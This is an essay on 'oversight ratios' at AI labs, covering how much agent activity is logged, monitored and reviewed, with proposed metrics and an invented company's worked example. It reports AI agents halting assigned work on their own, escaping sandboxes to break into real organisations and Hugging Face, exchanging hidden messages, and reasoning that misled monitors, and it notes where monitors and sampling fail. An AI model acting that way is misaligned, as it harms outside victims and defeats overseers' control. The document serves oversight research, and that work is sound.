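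Records help only if somebody reads them, though. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes a safety experiment in which several Claude agents shared a notebook. One agent objected to part of its task, stopped doing that part and wrote down its decision, and others followed. The researchers were mainly tracking automated scores, which looked normal, and nobody opened the notebook for three days. No harm resulted, but this is a clearer example of thin human attention than the deleted jobs, because the evidence was there to read.

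### Break-ins during security tests

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. The tests were meant to run in a simulated network with no internet connection, but the models had internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, which had built the test environments. In the most serious case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another case, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems.

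The immediate cause was a misconfiguration, but thin checking probably explains why it lasted. The first of the three incidents happened in April. Anthropic's automated systems generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and the company doesn't say how large a sample. Six of the 141,006 runs it later searched involved a break-in. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of those six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance.

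Yet Anthropic had the capacity to look. It began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, and had found all three break-ins by the next day. It could presumably have run a similar search in May. In Chan and colleagues' terms, Anthropic's achieved oversight had fallen short of its oversight capacity. Testing the connection before each evaluation would have taken even less work, because a test can find an open connection whether or not a model uses it, while only about one run in 23,500 led to a break-in.

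thezvi draws an uncomfortable conclusion from this. Anthropic's case that its models pose little risk rests partly on the claim that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour. Here it took another company's disclosure to make Anthropic search.

Reading more transcripts might not have been enough either. Anthropic later ran its existing offline monitor on the three incidents. The monitor flagged about half of the actions during one attack. It would have caught another, but probably only because the model eventually wrote about the harm. It would probably have missed the run with the malicious package, where it flagged only about 1% of actions. The model's written reasoning treated the environment as a simulation, which misled the monitor. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions.

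### Did the incidents fall in traffic sampled at 0.2%?

The earlier claim that the incidents behind Anthropic's raised risk rating all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2% is doubtful. It comes from *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, which also attributes the higher rating mainly to tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute ran those tests itself, whereas the 0.2% rate, as thezvi quotes it, applies to Anthropic's internal traffic. Anthropic hadn't yet reviewed the institute's transcripts when it published its report.

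The sampling rate might have applied to Anthropic's own tests if they counted as internal traffic. But Anthropic had said in April that its offline monitoring excluded most evaluations, so it may not have sampled some of these tests.

Even a 0.2% rate wouldn't fully explain a miss. The run with the malicious package lasted about 1,880 actions. If the monitor had picked each one independently with a probability of 0.2%, the chance that it read at least one would have been

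1 − 0.998^1,880 ≈ 98%

The monitor would have had about a 4% chance of reading and flagging at least one action if it flagged 1% of the actions it read, and about an 85% chance if it flagged 50%. These figures are rough because actions in the same run aren't really independent. Higher coverage would also have helped, since a monitor that read every action and flagged 1% would have produced around 19 flags. But Anthropic still thinks the monitor would probably have missed the incident, which suggests a few scattered flags would not have been enough.

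### Searching 481 million transcripts

In its July search, Anthropic used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The agents overlooked some transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while assembling material for METR. The transcripts showed a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Rep. Casar's office had asked Anthropic whether the first three incidents were the only ones.

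Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. These included records from reinforcement learning and from many evaluations unrelated to hacking. Anthropic first filtered the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million, or 1.9%, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

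This is much better evidence than the July search, but it has the usual weakness of two-stage review, because Claude reviewed only transcripts that contained a recognisable sign of internet access. Finding the four known incidents again also doesn't establish a high detection rate. A search that caught half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and people who have just studied four incidents will tend to design a search that finds them.

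Retrospective scanning can raise the coverage of past activity close to 100% and alert victims who would otherwise never know. Anthropic had managed to reach two organisations by the end of July, and neither had detected the break-ins. But a scan can't undo the harm, and the January incident had gone undiscovered for about seven months. The runs involved each took 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even a monitor with an hour's delay might have cut some of them short.

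Scanning is also limited to the records a company has kept. Anthropic could search the contractors' conversations because it had retained the transcripts, even though the system had logged no flags. It had no such record of the agents that deleted the jobs.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that few other developers could afford a search this large and that legal duties to report an incident begin only when the company knows about it. A company that never searches may therefore have nothing to report, which gives it a reason not to look.

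### Warnings at OpenAI

People at OpenAI saw warning signs, but the tests continued. In July 2026, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI's technical report gives the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
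|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through an internal service, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about activity in the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5–6 July | After the service failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it | Took it offline and rebuilt it with new restrictions |
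| 7 July | | Resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again, and later used a flaw OpenAI didn't know about | Did not detect it |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Did not detect it |
| 19–20 July | An alert led investigators to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | Stopped the tests |

The decision on 27 June is the clearest failure to act in the four cases. The alert had worked, and responders had traced the activity to its source two weeks before the break-in. They also knew that agents were using the service to exchange messages. Their advice may have seemed reasonable, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe networks. But in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message exchange or understand why it mattered.

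More responders would have helped only if overwork explains that decision, and OpenAI doesn't report how many alerts its staff were handling. Its remedies include clearer rules for escalation and for who may stop a test, which suggests it sees unclear responsibility as the main problem. OpenAI now expects staff who receive an alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule would probably have stopped the June test.

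OpenAI had also concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding, where it reported 99.9% coverage in March, and paid less attention to research work such as these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is decent evidence that wider coverage would have helped, but OpenAI made the estimate after expanding the system in response to the incident, and an alert had already failed to stop the tests in June.

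The alert that finally led to the discovery came partly by luck. It was about agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, three days before the alert.

The tasks OpenAI gave its agents are the best sign that its activity had outgrown its checking. No model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the test's developers had said that some of the tasks might be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI says the scale of its training also makes it hard to ensure that every training task can be solved as intended. After the incident, it reviewed millions of past runs and found that, in one training run behind the research model, agents had increasingly probed their surroundings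 as training went on. Some had earned rewards for doing so. Better checks on the tasks, or an earlier review of those runs, might have revealed the problem months before.

### How far the cases support the thesis

The cases support the claim that gaps in checking let problems last longer, but they give much weaker support to the claim that deployment growing faster than oversight caused those gaps.

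| Incident | Main cause | Would twice as much of the same checking have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor traffic at Anthropic | Wrong setting | No |
| Deleted jobs at Anthropic | Outdated instructions and unmonitored use | No |
| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests | Open connection, followed by review of only a sample | Probably, for some of them |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Software flaws and a failure to act on warnings | Possibly, if responders were overworked |

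None of the disclosures shows how the oversight ratio changed over time. Testing the thesis on Anthropic's break-ins, for example, would require the share of evaluation transcripts that Anthropic reviewed in early 2025 and in early 2026. The amount of testing certainly grew. Anthropic began its hacking evaluations in February 2025 with 40 challenges, and by July 2026 it had at least 141,006 runs to search. These two numbers aren't comparable, because testers run each challenge many times. The amount of review may also have grown as fast as the amount of testing.

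The UK AI Security Institute's tests are the closest comparison with oversight at a smaller scale. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the institute ran one challenge 122 times between 25 and 28 July, and in ten runs models took unauthorised action against real targets. The institute reported this on 4 August, within about a week, whereas Anthropic's break-ins went unnoticed for months. The smaller number of runs does not necessarily explain the faster detection, because with harm in 8% of them, reading about 35 at random would have given a 95% chance of finding a case. The institute had also given the models internet access on purpose, and it ran the tests just after OpenAI's disclosure, when testers had good reason to look.

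Growth may still have contributed indirectly. As a company adds test environments, outside partners and groups of users, it has more settings to check, and each one can fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic has admitted that faults in its training tasks were appearing faster than staff could fix them, so it seems plausible that checks on its settings had fallen behind too. But small companies also get settings wrong. The error in the contractor traffic could have happened with a tenth of the use, though it would have exposed about 13 million exchanges instead of 133 million.

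These four incidents are also a biased sample, because they include only harm that somebody found and disclosed. The sample would leave out any case where oversight was so thin that nobody noticed the harm.

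## How could a lab measure its ratios, and who else should see them?

A company could track its oversight ratios with seven measures, taken every quarter. Much of the data probably already exists in server records, logs and reviewers' software. It would be harder to count activity that nobody logs and to find out how much harm the checks miss.

### Seven measures

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator |
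|---|---|---|
| Share logged | Tokens in records complete enough to review | All tokens the company's models write |
| Share read by a monitor | Tokens a monitor reads | All tokens the company's models write |
| Planted cases reaching a person | Planted test cases that a reviewer opens | All planted test cases |
| Reviewer minutes per case | Minutes reviewers spend on cases | Cases they open |
| Backlog | Cases still unopened at the end of the quarter | Cases sent to reviewers that quarter |
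| Share under standing permission | Actions that run under an allow-rule or with prompts turned off | All agent actions |
| Evaluation effort per release | Testers' hours and, separately, computing time | Models released, including for internal use only |

The first two measures share a denominator because, if the company divided the tokens its monitor read by the tokens it logged, it could raise its coverage by logging less. Tokens are the easiest unit to count in unlogged sessions, since the servers that run the models can count them without saving the text. Only the tokens that models write should count. An agent may reread its whole session at every step, so including the tokens it reads would give long sessions far too much weight.

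If a session left no record, the company can only estimate the number of actions from the number of tokens, and it should assume that nobody approved them unless it has evidence that someone did. Anthropic's published figures on standing permissions mostly count users or sessions rather than actions, but one user with a broad allow-rule may run more actions than a hundred careful users.

Alongside the backlog, a lab needs to measure the median wait between an action and the moment a person opens its case. Unopened cases must count as still waiting. Otherwise reviewers could shorten the median by ignoring old cases and opening only new ones.

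The company should also record when somebody stops the agent, because the time to review doesn't show how long the agent kept running afterwards. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI case in which the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours.

### Why an overall average misleads

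Each measure needs a separate figure for each level of risk, because high-risk work may be a small part of the total. Suppose it makes up 5% of a company's tokens. If coverage of that work falls from 100% to 40%, overall coverage drops by only 3 percentage points. If coverage of everything else rises by 4 points at the same time, overall coverage goes up.

The risk level should depend on what an agent can reach, such as production systems, training code or customers' data, because the company can establish that before a session starts. Sorting by how dangerous each action looks would rely on the same judgement that the measures have to test. The company should use the agent's actual access rather than its intended access. The security tests in which Claude models broke into real organisations would have looked low-risk from their design, which included no internet connection.

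If the company later moves a type of work to a different risk level, it should recalculate the previous quarter's figures. Otherwise the move could look like a change in the checking.

### Finding the denominator

A company should start with an inventory of every place where its models run, because starting from its logs would leave out whatever it doesn't log. The inventory should include customer products, internal coding tools, training runs, evaluations, contractors' platforms, partners' test environments and employees with exemptions. For each one, the company should record how many tokens the models write, what agents there can reach, and whether logs and monitors cover them.

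The inventory may be incomplete too, so the company needs an independent total to compare it with. Suppose its servers generated 500 billion tokens in a quarter, but the places in the inventory account for only 460 billion. The company should record the other 40 billion as unlogged, high-risk activity until someone traces them.

The amount of activity on some services is hard to estimate. Bot Mutiny reports that when Rein and Kaufman estimated how much of OpenAI's agent activity was eligible for monitoring, they left out agents on an internal research service because they couldn't tell how much ran there. A company that can't measure a service's activity can report its coverage as a range. Suppose its monitor reads 392 billion of 400 billion known tokens, or 98%. If an unmonitored service adds between 20 billion and 100 billion tokens to the total, coverage is between 78% and 93%.

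Agents also shouldn't be able to alter the servers' counts. Rein argues that companies should treat the systems that record agents' work as critical to security, because a record is useless against an agent that can tamper with it. If an agent deleted part of its log but couldn't change the server's token count, the two would no longer match.

### Planted test cases

Coverage measures only how much a monitor reads. To test what happens to a harmful action, Anthropic and OpenAI use the simulated attacks mentioned earlier, such as a transcript of a model sabotaging safety research.

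For each planted transcript, a company can record whether the monitor read it, whether the filter kept it, and whether a reviewer opened and escalated it. Reviewers shouldn't know which transcripts are planted, but someone outside the team needs to, so they can step in before a reviewer shuts down a working service over an invented attack.

If the company plants the cases only in traffic that the monitor reads, it measures the detection rate, d. Spreading them across the inventory in proportion to activity instead measures something close to s × d, the chance of catching a given harmful act. A case assigned to a place with no logs can't reach the monitor, so it counts as missed.

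The number of planted cases also affects how precise the estimate is. If 62% of 200 planted cases reach a person, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. With 20 cases, it would be about 21 points, too wide to detect most changes from one quarter to the next.

Test cases also become less useful over time, because engineers tend to adjust a monitor until it catches the ones it missed. The company could reuse half the cases each quarter, so that results stay comparable, and replace the other half with new ones. If results improve only on the reused cases, the engineers have probably fitted the monitor to them.

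GovAI recommends that companies publish two of these figures: the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment, and the share of planted transcripts that the monitoring process sends to human review. It also asks for the time between an attack and its detection, alongside the escalation rates and realistic test cases discussed earlier. Together, these would let outsiders judge most of an offline monitoring system. However, reviewers may not read every case they are sent, so with a large backlog GovAI's second figure could be much higher than the share of planted cases a person opens.

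### Two quarters at an invented company

Larkfield, an invented AI company, keeps a one-page record of its internal agents. Each quarter, it planted 200 test cases in high-risk activity and 100 in other activity. Its counts of cases sent to reviewers exclude these test cases.

| Measure | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written, high-risk | 20 billion | 40 billion |
| Tokens written, other | 180 billion | 460 billion |
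| Logged, high-risk | 95% | 90% |
| Logged, other | 78% | 90% |
| **Read by a monitor, all activity** | **60%** | **80%** |
| Read by a monitor, high-risk | 90% | 75% |
| Read by a monitor, other | 57% | 80% |
| **Planted cases reaching a person, high-risk** | **62%** | **41%** |
| Planted cases reaching a person, other | 30% | 33% |
| Cases sent to reviewers, high-risk | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| Cases sent to reviewers, other | 1,000 | 3,600 |
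| Still unopened, high-risk | 11% | 29% |
| Still unopened, other | 32% | 47% |
| Median wait, high-risk | 6 hours | 30 hours |
| Median wait, other | 20 hours | 12 days |
| Reviewer minutes per case, high-risk | 30 | 18 |
| Reviewer minutes per case, other | 10 | 8 |
| Actions under standing permission, high-risk | 20% | 35% |
| Actions under standing permission, other | 75% | 80% |
| Testers' hours per release, new top model | 900 | 700 |
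| Testers' hours per release, smaller update | 300 | 300 |
| Chip-hours per release, new top model | 30,000 | 140,000 |
| Chip-hours per release, smaller update | 10,000 | 20,000 |

Larkfield could truthfully announce that its monitor's coverage rose from 60% to 80% while activity grew two and a half times. But the share of planted high-risk cases that reached a person fell by 21 percentage points. With 200 planted cases in each quarter, the margin of error on that fall is about 10 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

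Tracking the planted cases shows where Larkfield lost them. In the first quarter, the monitor read 180 of the 200 high-risk cases. In the second, it read only 150 because Larkfield had opened a new research platform before the monitor could read its logs. The monitor and its filter worked equally well in both quarters, passing on 139 cases in the first and 116 in the second. Reviewers opened 124 of the 139, but only 82 of the 116. At their earlier rate, they would have opened about 103.

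The backlog grew partly because of the expansion that Larkfield would announce. The monitor read far more of the activity outside the high-risk category, and cases from that activity rose from 1,000 to 3,600. Reviewers worked about 10% more hours overall but spent less time on high-risk cases, 360 hours instead of 445. They may also have judged those cases less well, since they escalated 90% of the planted ones they opened in the first quarter (112 of 124) and 80% in the second (66 of 82). Of all the planted high-risk attacks, Larkfield escalated 56% in the first quarter and 33% in the second.

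GovAI's second figure would have fallen less, from about 70% to 58%, because it counts cases the process sends to reviewers whether or not anyone opens them.

### What outsiders can see now

None of the main arrangements for outside scrutiny appears to require a company to calculate or publish an oversight ratio, though several could reveal one.

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the company's safeguards and discuss how effective they are, but it doesn't have to include coverage, reviewers' time or the amount of AI activity. Anthropic must also report noteworthy changes in its safeguards, but this might not cover a ratio that falls only because AI use grows. If agent use grew eightfold while reviewers kept reading 50 transcripts a week, the ratio would fall without any change in safeguards.

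The policy assigns a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources" to carry it out, but doesn't define "sufficient". In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund suggest that the company could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. This would stop the numerator from shrinking, but the ratio could still fall as use grew.

Anthropic's plans for when AI can automate AI research include an "eyes on everything" goal of logging all critical AI-development activity and having AI analyse the logs. Reaching it could bring the first two measures close to 100% for that activity. A lot would depend on what Anthropic counts as critical, and people might still read very few of the resulting cases.

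Williams and Freund point out that Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automating AI research and omits information readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can also request a review.

Assessors who work inside a company can see more than it publishes. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so the company shows it to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

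METR had worked under more restrictive terms before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing.

Better access for an outside evaluator doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but METR was still able to publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It could report oversight ratios the same way, for example by saying that high-risk coverage had fallen without revealing which systems the monitor didn't cover.

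OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. METR's part is the most relevant to oversight ratios. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a further METR assessment of its monitors, according to the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026, cited earlier as thezvi). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI examining, among other things, whether models try to subvert their controls during internal use.

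Apollo has also proposed claims about monitoring for an embedded assessor to test. The first claim in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) is that monitors operate in every internal setting where the company uses its models. Testing this claim would expose any setting missing from the inventory. An assessor would also need to know what share of the activity each monitor reads.

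The pilot has tighter limits than Anthropic's arrangement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* confirms that its six-week access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but its unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could learn of a problem that the public report has to omit.

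The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a duty to provide resources for oversight. Companies that sign it agree to give the people who manage systemic risks appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. What is appropriate depends on the risks the models pose, and the Code sets no amount per action, user or token. Its nearest equivalent to a ratio is the 20 business days it suggests for many evaluations. Signatories also produce safety reports, which Williams and Freund think cover broadly the same information as Anthropic's Risk Reports. The EU's AI Office could presumably ask for oversight ratios when it reads these reports.

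### Objections to measuring and publishing

Staff may learn to improve the figures without improving the oversight. They could plant easy test cases, leave files open to add reviewer minutes, or run a monitor that only skims everything. Some of these tricks would show up elsewhere in the record. For example, a monitor that skims would raise coverage but miss more planted cases. Easy test cases are harder to detect from the figures, so an outside assessor should write at least some of the planted cases and decide when to insert them.

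Repeating the same tests also lets an assessor check a company's claim of improvement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

A more serious worry is that publishing gaps in monitoring could help attackers, including an AI agent that has read about how it is monitored. If a company announced that nobody monitored a particular research platform, anyone planning misuse would know to use that platform. The company can instead give the full record to an assessor in confidence and publish only broad figures, perhaps three months late. Anthropic has already published sampling rates as low as 0.02%, so it evidently considers some disclosure safe.

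Confidential reporting also protects commercial secrets. Ratios help protect them even when published, because a company can report that a monitor reads 75% of high-risk activity without revealing how many tokens its models generate.

METR has considered a different danger, that reporting duties might discourage companies from looking for risks. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, an AI-written summary, lists this concern along with the leaking of competitive information. It also describes METR's suggestion that companies share some material only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. Reporting oversight ratios should discourage companies less than reporting incident counts, because a company that searches harder may have more incidents to report but will also have higher coverage.

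Figures from different companies may not be comparable. One company may count a shell script as a single action, while another may count each command in it. One may plant obvious attacks and another subtle ones, so that catching 80% at the first is a worse result than catching 50% at the second. A ranking based on such figures would be misleading. But a company can compare its own figures from one quarter to the next, which is enough to reveal a decline.

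A shared assessor could make comparisons between companies fairer by applying the same definitions and planted cases to each. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* suggests that this is practical, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models during the same month.

All of this depends on the assessor, and Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be an effective check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges was writing in September, before METR's six staff had their new access, but six people are still very few for a company of Anthropic's size. They could probably verify a quarterly record by recounting a sample of it and planting their own cases, which is far less work than reviewing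 the agents' activity themselves.

Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. If it did, outsiders could no longer track any ratio that only METR had seen. That is a good reason for companies to publish at least the overall trend at each risk level.

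## How could a lab decide whether a ratio is still acceptable?

Nobody knows the right oversight ratio for an AI agent, so a company can't compare its figures with an agreed standard. It can instead re-underwrite the ratio, which means writing down why it accepted the present ratio and deciding again when those reasons no longer hold. Without this process, Larkfield, the invented company whose monitoring coverage rose while fewer planted attacks reached a person, could read its quarterly figures and continue as before.

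### What to write down

The record should state the assumptions behind the decision specifically enough that later measurements could contradict them. "About one seriously harmful act per billion tokens" meets this standard, but "our agents are low-risk" is too vague to be proven false. Suppose Larkfield wrote this record at the start of July for its high-risk internal agents.

| Entry | Larkfield's record |
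|---|---|
| Volume | 20 billion tokens a quarter, with approval for up to 30 billion |
| Risk | About one seriously harmful act per billion tokens |
| Detection | 62% of planted attacks reach a person, after a median wait of 6 hours |
| Expected misses | About 8 harmful acts a quarter now, and 11 at 30 billion tokens |
| Reason for accepting this | Larkfield has tested its backups and could undo most of the likely damage |
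| Expiry date | 31 December |
| Triggers for an earlier review | Volume above 30 billion tokens a quarter, a new model, wider access for agents, a serious incident, or fewer than 55% of planted attacks reaching a person |
| Who decides | The head of security |

The expected number of misses is the number of harmful acts times the share that no person sees, or 20 × 0.38, which is about 8. The risk figure is the weakest input, so the record should also give the highest rate that Larkfield's checks can't rule out.

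### Expiry dates and triggers

An expiry date catches gradual changes that nobody thinks to report, but it may come too late when use grows fast. If use doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold before an annual review. If it doubled every month, as the cost of researchers' coding-agent use at OpenAI recently did, it would grow that much in a quarter.

Doubling the volume can more than double the harm that gets through. If Larkfield's reviewers are already working at full capacity, they will catch about 12 harmful acts a quarter whether there are 20 or 40, so expected misses would rise from about 8 to about 28. That is a reason to set the trigger for high-risk work below a doubling, as Larkfield did.

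A new model should trigger a review even if use stays flat, because the old risk and detection figures describe a different system. The review can be short if the new model behaves much like the old one.

The company also has to decide in advance what happens if nobody renews the approval. If the old arrangement continues, the expiry date has no effect. Switching the agents off could cause harm if a service depends on them, so a better default is to cut them back to the last approved volume or to narrower permissions. Anyone who wants to expand their use then has a reason to get the review done.

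### Who decides

The decision should belong to someone who has the authority to slow deployment and whose targets don't depend on deployment. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on the company's Risk Reports, and they receive the internal criticism along with the report. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers impose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the decision.

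Parts of the policy come close to re-underwriting. Each report must revisit certain decisions to use a model internally and discuss whether they still look reasonable given new information. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed. But heavier use of a model it has already analysed apparently wouldn't trigger this requirement. An analysis of the heavier use could wait up to six months for the next regular report. If use were growing eightfold a year, it would nearly triple in that time.

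### One decision worked through

In the quarter ending in September, Larkfield's high-risk agents wrote 40 billion tokens, and only 41% of planted attacks reached a human reviewer. If the risk per token hasn't changed, Larkfield now misses about 24 harmful acts a quarter, more than twice the 11 it approved. If Larkfield had counted tokens weekly, it would have seen that it was over this limit well before the quarter ended.

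The head of security can add oversight capacity, slow deployment, narrow the agents' permissions or accept the lower ratio. The calculations below use Larkfield's earlier figures. They assume that reviewers keep spending 18 minutes on each high-risk case, and that the research platform the monitor can't read accounts for about 6.7 billion of the 40 billion tokens.

| Choice | High-risk tokens a quarter | Planted attacks reaching a person | Harmful acts missed |
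|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 40 billion | 41% | 24 |
| Connect the platform to the monitor | 40 billion | 41% | 24 |
| Connect it and open every case | 40 billion | 70% | 12 |
| Cut high-risk use by about a third | 26 billion | 58% | 11 |
| Remove the platform's high-risk access and open every case | 33 billion | 70% | 10 |

Connecting the platform doesn't help by itself, because the monitor would send more cases to reviewers who already can't open them all. Even opening every case isn't quite enough at the present volume, because the monitor and its filter fail to pass about 30% of the attacks on to reviewers. Cutting use works without hiring anyone, but it means giving up a third of the work.

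Larkfield chooses to remove the platform's access to production systems, training code and customers' data. Opening every remaining case takes about 150 more reviewer hours a quarter, which can come from the roughly 250 hours Larkfield spends on lower-risk cases, though that leaves much less time for those cases. Larkfield also hires a full-time reviewer, because returning to 30 minutes per high-risk case would take about 490 more hours than reviewers now spend. In the new record, Larkfield approves 33 billion tokens until the end of March.

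The head of security could also have accepted the lower ratio. Misses would stay within 11 at the present volume and detection rate if the agents were slightly more than twice as safe as Larkfield assumed in July, but Larkfield would need evidence of this, of the kind that distinguishes an efficient decline from a dangerous one. Or Larkfield could decide that the agents' work is now valuable enough to justify 24 misses. That might be a bad decision, but a named person would at least be responsible for it.

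These sums count attacks that reach a person, however late. The median wait has grown to 30 hours, which is too late to prevent the deletion of a database. Narrower permissions are therefore worth more than the table shows when Larkfield can't undo the harm.

### Anthropic's month-long freeze

The closest real case is Anthropic's overhaul of its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks it uses to train its models. The following description is the company's own, published on 31 August 2026.

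A flawed training environment can teach a model to cheat. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, including on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments responsible.

Anthropic's checks had grown from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during training, but by spring they could no longer keep up with the new environments. The company also found that some runs had accidentally trained on models' written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning.

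During the month-long freeze on changes that began in April, staff rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, while each environment's owners tested and repaired it. They found flaws in more than 10% of the environments in use, including rewards for cheating, broken tasks and wrong settings. Anthropic required each flawed environment to be repaired and certified again before it could return to use in a training run.

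Re-certification is the step most like re-underwriting, because earlier approvals no longer counted for the repaired environments. But it couldn't help with flaws that people refused to recognise, such as those that were correctly flagged but that reviewers dismissed. Counting only completed reviews would have made those dismissals look like successes. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

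Anthropic also temporarily reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. In early April, the security team had judged that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because of the company's own use of autonomous agents, and that security had to "scale with the environment rather than operate at a fixed capacity." Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Exit criteria are a good way to keep an effort from fading once attention moves elsewhere, although Anthropic hasn't published the ones it used.

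This effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, which is where the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July happened. A company can only reassess whether to accept the risks it has listed. After the break-ins, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for unreleased models for several weeks. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments had to wait for a person to review them, so the speed of review limited how soon they could restart.

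Anthropic published this account a month after disclosing the break-ins, when it had good reason to stress its precautions. It doesn't say how many environments or reviewers it had, so outsiders can't calculate the ratio before or after the freeze. Anthropic suspects that its work on environments prevented worse incidents, but the evidence is indirect. When it deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments, that model broke out of its sandbox in simulations and attacked other simulated systems. None of the released models it tested behaved as badly. The experiment shows that training on flawed environments can do serious damage, but it doesn't show how much damage the freeze prevented.

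### A crude limit for banks

Banking regulators have long experience with a fixed minimum. Their main rules set a bank's capital according to the riskiness of its assets, so a company loan needs more capital than a government bond. That works only if somebody has judged the risks correctly. Before the financial crisis of 2007–09, many banks borrowed excessively while their risk-based ratios looked strong, according to the BIS's *Basel III leverage ratio framework* (2017). The Basel Committee, which drafts international banking standards, therefore added a limit that ignores risk:

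Tier 1 capital ÷ total exposure ≥ 3%

A bank's Tier 1 capital must be at least 3% of its total exposure. Tier 1 capital is mainly shareholders' money and retained profits, and total exposure includes the bank's assets and commitments such as guarantees. A bank with $1,000 billion of exposure therefore needs at least $30 billion of Tier 1 capital, however safe it believes its assets to be. The Basel Committee's *Leverage ratio* describes this requirement as a simple backstop to the risk-based rules.

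A backstop can cause trouble if it becomes the strictest limit. Suppose the risk-based rule requires capital equal to 10% of a bank's company loans and nothing for government bonds. A bank with $800 billion of bonds and $200 billion of loans needs $20 billion under that rule, but $30 billion under the leverage ratio. If it swaps $100 billion of bonds for loans, its risky loans grow by 50% but it needs no extra capital, because the risk-based requirement rises only to the $30 billion it already has.

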